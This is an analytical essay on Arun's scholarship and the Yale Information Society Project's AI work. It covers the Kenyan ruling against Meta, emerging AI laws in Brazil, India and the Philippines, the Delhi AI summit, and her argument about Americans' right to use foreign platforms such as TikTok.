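A Kenyan court ruled against Meta in April 2025, although if companies can overwhelm strong states, weaker ones should have even less chance. The court held that plaintiffs could sue Meta in Kenya over its alleged role in promoting posts that led to ethnic violence in Ethiopia, according to a plaintiff quoted in a Reuters report that Arun shared. One plaintiff, Abrham Meareg, says Facebook posts led to his father's murder in 2021.

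The plaintiffs pointed to the moderators in Nairobi who handled posts from the region. Meta had gained cheap labour by outsourcing this work, which also gave the plaintiffs a link to Kenya. Arun welcomed the ruling as "a transnational approach for a transnational company", and it suggests that cross-border remedies do not require a treaty.

The ruling decided only where the plaintiffs could bring their case. They would still have to prove that Meta was responsible, and they might struggle to enforce a Kenyan judgment against a company whose assets are mostly elsewhere. A company can also respond by moving the work that exposes it to lawsuits. After moderators in Nairobi sued over their own working conditions, Meta's contractors moved moderation work to Ghana. Arun predicts this behaviour, and a second court would have to start again.

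A broader objection is that Arun's account mostly treats countries in the Global South as places where companies act, although their governments make their own choices about AI. India approved a five-year, $1.25 billion programme in 2024 to build up its AI industry, and African AI startups have raised $803 million since 2019, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. India is also OpenAI's second-largest market, with around 100 million users. A market that large gives the Indian government some of the bargaining power that Bradford attributes to the EU, if it chooses to regulate strictly. In the Free Basics case, an Indian regulator defied a large American company.

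These choices are still constrained. ORF Middle East calls the gap in available capital "structural, not transitional", and the African total over several years is tiny compared with what one large American company spends on AI in one year. The Indian news outlet BehanBox reported that technology companies and startups had a "dominant presence" at India's AI summit in 2026. Indonesia chose to sign its trade deal, but under threat of a 32% tariff.

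A government's freedom to choose an AI system also does little for citizens who have no say in the choice. Arun had already distinguished elites in the Global South from the poor in her 2019 chapter, and no one forced Salta's ministry to adopt its pregnancy predictions. The objection therefore leaves her concern for vulnerable people intact, but it weakens the idea that foreign companies are the main cause of the harm, since governments sometimes want these systems as much as the companies do.

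Arun's remedy, harmonised rules, is also harder to carry out because some of the governments that would have to agree on them are customers for the products. By Arun's account, companies already influence treaties, and a single global negotiation would let them concentrate their lobbying. Arun wants regulators to identify "the algorithmic equivalent of DDT", and the best model may be the treaty that covers DDT, the Stockholm Convention of 2001. This fairly modest treaty restricts a specific list of chemicals and lets countries that need DDT against malaria keep using it.

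## AI in the centre's fellowships, events and publications, 2025 to 2026

The ISP's resident fellowship brings early-career scholars to New Haven. Its autumn 2025 call for 2026–27 fellows, *The Information Society Project Fellow* (Yale Information Society Project, 2025), especially encouraged projects on artificial intelligence and on the digital public sphere. Its examples were freedom of speech, content moderation, privacy, antitrust and algorithmic governance.

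At the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Arun circulated a call for fellowships starting in 2023. It had the same five examples but put them all under the digital public sphere and did not mention AI. The centre was already interested in AI, however. Yale Information Society Project's *Information Society Project, Resident Fellowship* (2016) lists "Algorithmic Decisionmaking & Artificial Intelligence" among many research areas, alongside art law and bioethics. AI has moved up the centre's agenda since then.

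The fellowship pays $70,000 a year plus Yale benefits and a travel stipend, and the ISP may renew it for a second year. It is for recent graduates of law schools or doctoral programmes who want academic careers. Fellows must write at least two scholarly works a year, take part in the centre's events and spend at least three full days a week in New Haven. These terms suit aspiring professors better than people who want to advise regulators soon, so the new priority will probably affect legal scholarship before it affects policy. The ISP also takes self-funded fellows at any time of year, which mainly helps people with savings or an employer willing to support them.

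### Counting the talks

From October 2025 to 5 February 2026, the Yale Information Society Project advertised at least 21 events on Bluesky, six of which had AI in the title. Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University gave a talk titled "Against AI Half Measures" and returned in January with his colleague Jessica Silbey to present "How AI Destroys Institutions". Matthew Sag of Emory University discussed how fair use and licensing could coexist for generative AI. The other three were John Wihbey's talk on AI and social media, Alicia Solow-Niederman's talk on the demand side of AI, and a webinar on AI governance in the Majority World. Laura DeNardis's lunch talk might count as a seventh, because the project announced it as "Authenticity in an Artificial Society" but later thanked her for "Authenticity in an AI Society".

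Two of the 16 events in October and November were about AI, as were four of the five from January to 5 February. Five events are too few to show a trend towards AI.

The webinar was the only event with the Majority World in its title. A talk on China's social credit system would also count as a Global South event under the usual geographic definition.

The count shows that AI was a regular subject at the centre but did not crowd out others, including broadband policy, hate speech and reproductive justice. It relies on titles, which are a crude guide to content. Kate Weisburd's "The Hidden Automation of Reincarceration" and Mateusz Grochowski's talk on personalised prices and the "algorithmic self" both concern automated decisions, although neither title mentions AI. A speaker may also put "AI" in a title to attract an audience for an older argument about copyright or monopoly. The count does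 not show who came, what they learned or whether anyone changed a paper as a result.

### The webinar on Brazil, India and the Philippines

Kenzo Soares, the MWI Fellow, organised and moderated the webinar on 21 January 2026. According to the invitation, which Arun shared, the discussion would cover how "emerging AI laws" in Brazil, India and the Philippines were influencing technology policy, electoral integrity and AI safety.

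All three speakers worked in the countries they discussed, unlike most speakers on the Majority World at the ISP's 2024 propaganda conference. Carlos Affonso Souza directs the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, Jhalak Kakkar runs the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, and Paolo Tamase is associate dean of law at the University of the Philippines. Holding the event online made it easier to include them because nobody needed a visa. The ISP still relied partly on people it knew. Souza had spoken at the 2024 conference, and Arun founded the centre that Kakkar runs.

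None of the three countries had a general AI law in January 2026, so "emerging" was the right word. Brazil was the closest. Its Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, with three senators opposed, according to Congresso em Foco. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The risk level depends on an assessment of how each system affects people's lives and fundamental rights, and each level has its own rules (Brasil de Fato, 2024). This assessment is close to the mandatory human rights assessments that Arun proposed in 2019.

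The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). It had not come to a vote by late May 2026. By then the government had added a second bill to create the national system of regulators that would enforce the first, according to a commentary in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026). Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal agencies, which probably explains the second bill. The commentary warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could instead make them unpredictable.

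Brazilian legislators are also working on narrower bills. In June 2026 a congressional committee approved one that would let consumers of AI services request human review of automated decisions and would require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). For someone denied a loan by a bank's software, the right to human review might matter more than the system of risk levels.

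India has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now. In November 2025 its technology ministry published governance guidelines that rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Binding rules followed in February 2026. Platforms must label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and must remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The labels help people who might be deceived, but the deadline is more worrying because it leaves companies little time to question an order that targets a critic of the government.

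The personal data law that India's Parliament passed in 2023 may affect AI more widely than any other Indian law. Its detailed rules take full effect in 2027, according to ICTworks' *India's Data Law Is Stricter Than GDPR* (2026). The law is looser than the GDPR in one respect that is important for AI developers, because it does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public. Companies therefore have more freedom to train models on Indians' public posts than they would have in Europe.

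In the Philippines, the most concrete measure so far concerns elections, one of Tamase's research subjects. Before the May 2025 vote, the Commission on Elections told candidates and parties to register their official social media accounts and disclose any use of AI in campaign material. The commission could adopt this modest, narrow rule without waiting for Congress. The rule does little about anonymous supporters, who have less reason to disclose anything. Legislators had filed several broader bills, including one in the Senate to create a national AI commission, but none had become law by the time of the webinar.

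The webinar's premise was that these countries are developing AI governance "beyond US and European frameworks". Brazil's bill, the most ambitious of the three, fits this description least well because its structure borrows so much from the EU. India and the Philippines have departed further from the European model, mainly by regulating less. A country can have good reasons to regulate less, such as a shortage of regulators, but doing so leaves people without the general protections that Arun wanted in 2019. The companies in *The Silicon Valley Effect* would also prefer less regulation.

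### Who had influence at the Delhi summit

A month after the webinar, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in the series of global AI summits held in a Majority World country. Kakkar helped write an assessment of it, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits the organisers for opening the summit to the public, for including civil society sessions in the main programme, and for a declaration on wider access to AI that more than 90 countries signed, including the United States and China.

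They doubt that this participation changed any decisions. On the day of the prime minister's speech, the organisers admitted heads of state and senior executives but not civil society groups. The commitments were voluntary, and no one is responsible for checking whether governments keep them. Academics and campaigners could speak on panels but had no part in setting the agenda, which the article calls a "participation paradox". Arun and her fellow panellists in North Carolina had drawn the same distinction between access and agency.

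Hickok and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the summits are run. The summits have no permanent secretariat and no settled way to choose a host. Switzerland learned only in New Delhi that it would host in 2027. A ministry or a large company can send a team at short notice, but a small organisation in Manila or Nairobi has to raise money for travel first, and the agenda may be fixed by then. Hickok and colleagues therefore want published procedures, a way to track commitments from one summit to the next, and sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

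All four authors work for organisations that would gain from these changes. Two are from the Delhi centre and two from the Global Network Initiative, and the organisations together held a side event for over 400 people during the summit. They may still be right, and the exclusion from the prime minister's day is a fact, but it is less clear that being excluded kept their views out of the declaration. By the article's own account, the declaration reflected several Majority World priorities, such as sovereignty and support for local innovation, but left out human rights. Majority World governments wanted those priorities and were often unenthusiastic about human rights, so including campaigners might have improved the debate without changing the text much.

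### What the fellows published

The ISP promoted publications by six of its fellows between late September and early November 2025. Three have AI in the title, and a fourth, by Ignacio Cofone, is about synthetic data, which developers use to build AI systems. The other two are about private messaging apps and the UN convention on cybercrime. AI was more prominent in the fellows' writing than in the talks, though the sample of publications is even smaller.

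In October the Yale Information Society Project announced that Madhavi Singh had written "The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews" for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Singh is also deputy director of the Thurman Arnold Project, Yale's antitrust programme. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Google draws on publishers' articles to write them, and a reader who is satisfied with the summary may never visit the publisher's site. In 2025 a publisher could keep its text out of the summaries only by giving up the ordinary previews that attract readers or by leaving Google's search results altogether.

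Antitrust law is relevant because Google dominates search. An American court ruled in 2024 that it had an illegal monopoly. A small search engine that made such a demand would lose its publishers, but few publishers can do without Google. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over the summaries in September 2025. Google replies that people find them useful and that they send traffic to a wider range of sites. That reply has some legal force, because American law generally lets even a monopolist improve its product. The publishers have a better argument that Google gives them no choice, since it could offer the same summaries while letting publishers refuse to contribute to them.

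Singh has also studied Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and other companies are building enormous data centres. Fortune (2025) called her draft the only detailed analysis of how the venture could stifle competition, and reported in its headline that a Yale expert thought Stargate "violates 135 years of antitrust law". Her own title, "Stargate or StarGatekeepers? Why This Joint Venture Deserves Scrutiny", is more cautious, which seems right. Companies that ought to compete may stop trying once they own something together, but courts usually weigh that danger against a joint venture's benefits, and few companies could pay for data centres this large by themselves.

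Julius Hattingh wrote "New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem" for Lawfare. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so a company can object that a duty to publish would destroy its property. California's 2025 law on frontier AI therefore lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An outside researcher still can't tell whether a redaction hides a valuable technique or an embarrassing test result, though a regulator with the power to read the original could. Arun had made a broader version of this point about trade secrets in her review of *Data Grab*.

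The third publication is Ge Chen's chapter on AI and freedom of expression in China, in a report by the research organisation The Future of Free Speech. The report compares how six jurisdictions regulate speech and tests how major chatbots respond to politically sensitive prompts.

### Arun on the right to use foreign platforms

Arun's main publication of 2026 is also about free expression, though it concerns Americans. In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May, Arun (2026) argues that the US Supreme Court misunderstood what was at stake when it upheld the law against TikTok.

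That law, passed in 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, in January 2025, the Court focused on the risk that China could obtain the personal data of TikTok's 170 million American users. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The Court decided that the law met this test.

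Arun starts from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office had detained a man's copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review* under a law that made people take extra steps to receive "communist propaganda" by mail. The Supreme Court struck down the law and recognised Americans' right to receive foreign ideas. Arun wants to extend this right to the means of exchanging ideas. An app like TikTok delivers ideas as a magazine does, but it also determines whom people meet and how they respond to each other. Even someone who only watches videos affects what the algorithm shows to others.

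She thinks the Court therefore underestimated how much speech the law would restrict. Videos from TikTok circulate on other platforms, and the app offers ways of communicating that American apps did not invent. Its rivals also change to keep up with it, as Instagram did when it turned to short videos. So the law also affects people who have never opened TikTok. Selling the app to Americans would not solve the problem, because new owners change the platforms they buy. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and altered its algorithms, the site began promoting a menswear writer, Derek Guy, to users everywhere, for reasons that remain unclear.

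The claim that the Court counted too few people is convincing, but the example of Instagram both supports and weakens the argument. Once American companies have copied the short video, their users keep it whether or not TikTok survives, so the public mainly stands to lose the next invention. That could be a serious loss, but a judge would find it hard to weigh against a specific risk to people's data. Arun also concedes that the copying may have done harm, for instance by making other apps more addictive.

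A larger difficulty is that a heavy burden on speech does not by itself make a law unconstitutional. Under the intermediate test, the burden must be no greater than the government's purpose requires, so Arun needs to identify a milder measure that would have protected the data about as well. She suggests duties of loyalty towards users, interoperability between platforms, antitrust enforcement and additional security rules. The first three would help users of any platform, but none would stop ByteDance from obeying a secret order from Beijing. Her argument therefore depends on the security rules, which she does not describe in detail.

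ByteDance agreed to license TikTok's algorithm to the new American owners. Arun acknowledges that this may preserve what made the app distinctive, but points out that the Court neither expected nor required it.

Although its subject is American, the article fits her earlier work. She notes that foreign apps offer Americans what American apps have long offered people in other countries. She also writes that the major Chinese platforms are the only alternative Americans have to public discussion ordered by their own "tech oligarchy", which is the Silicon Valley Effect seen from inside the United States.

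But that symmetry creates a problem for her. If other countries recognised the same right, it would protect Facebook in India as well as TikTok in Ohio, and governments that want to reduce Silicon Valley's power would have one fewer way to do so. Arun would presumably answer that a state may regulate a foreign app for what it does but should not ban it for being foreign. India's treatment of Free Basics in 2016 passes that test because the pricing rules applied to every company. Its 2020 ban on TikTok is less likely to pass. In this article Arun relies on the First Amendment, which doesn't protect users in India. International human rights law would have given her a basis for applying the principle in both countries, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers".

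Arun extends the argument to chatbots and mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose engineers had to innovate because they had limited access to the best Nvidia chips. Part of the argument applies to chatbots, because people increasingly use them to find information and a foreign one could widen the range of answers they see. The part about association applies less well, because a chatbot mostly connects its user with software, not other people. But a narrower alternative to a ban is easier to find. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American company can run them on its own servers without sending users' data to China. This would not remove any censorship the developers had trained into the model, but the Court in *Garland* did not base its decision on fears about content.

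### Frontier AI and political freedom

Further articles by Arun are due in the *Cornell Law Review* and the *Texas Law Review*, according to the Berkman Klein Center, which describes her as writing "in particular about frontier AI and social media". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. She draws on transnational law, constitutional law and tort law (under which injured people sue for compensation), and has taught a course on AI law and policy at Yale.

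The Berkman Klein Center scheduled a public conversation at Harvard for 19 November 2026 between Arun and Matt Botvinick, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and has a post at Yale Law School. Botvinick's book *AI and Political Freedom* (2026), the subject of the conversation, examines how AI could weaken democratic institutions and help autocrats, and how to guard against this.

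Botvinick's two posts are interesting given Arun's view that AI companies shape how people discuss regulation. They are an example of how closely the industry and the universities now overlap. An employee of an AI company may find some criticisms of it easier to make than others, but Botvinick may also know things about the technology that a law professor would struggle to find out. His book warns of dangers from his own employer's products, so treating it as lobbying would be too simple. A harder question for him is whether his remedies would limit what Anthropic may do.
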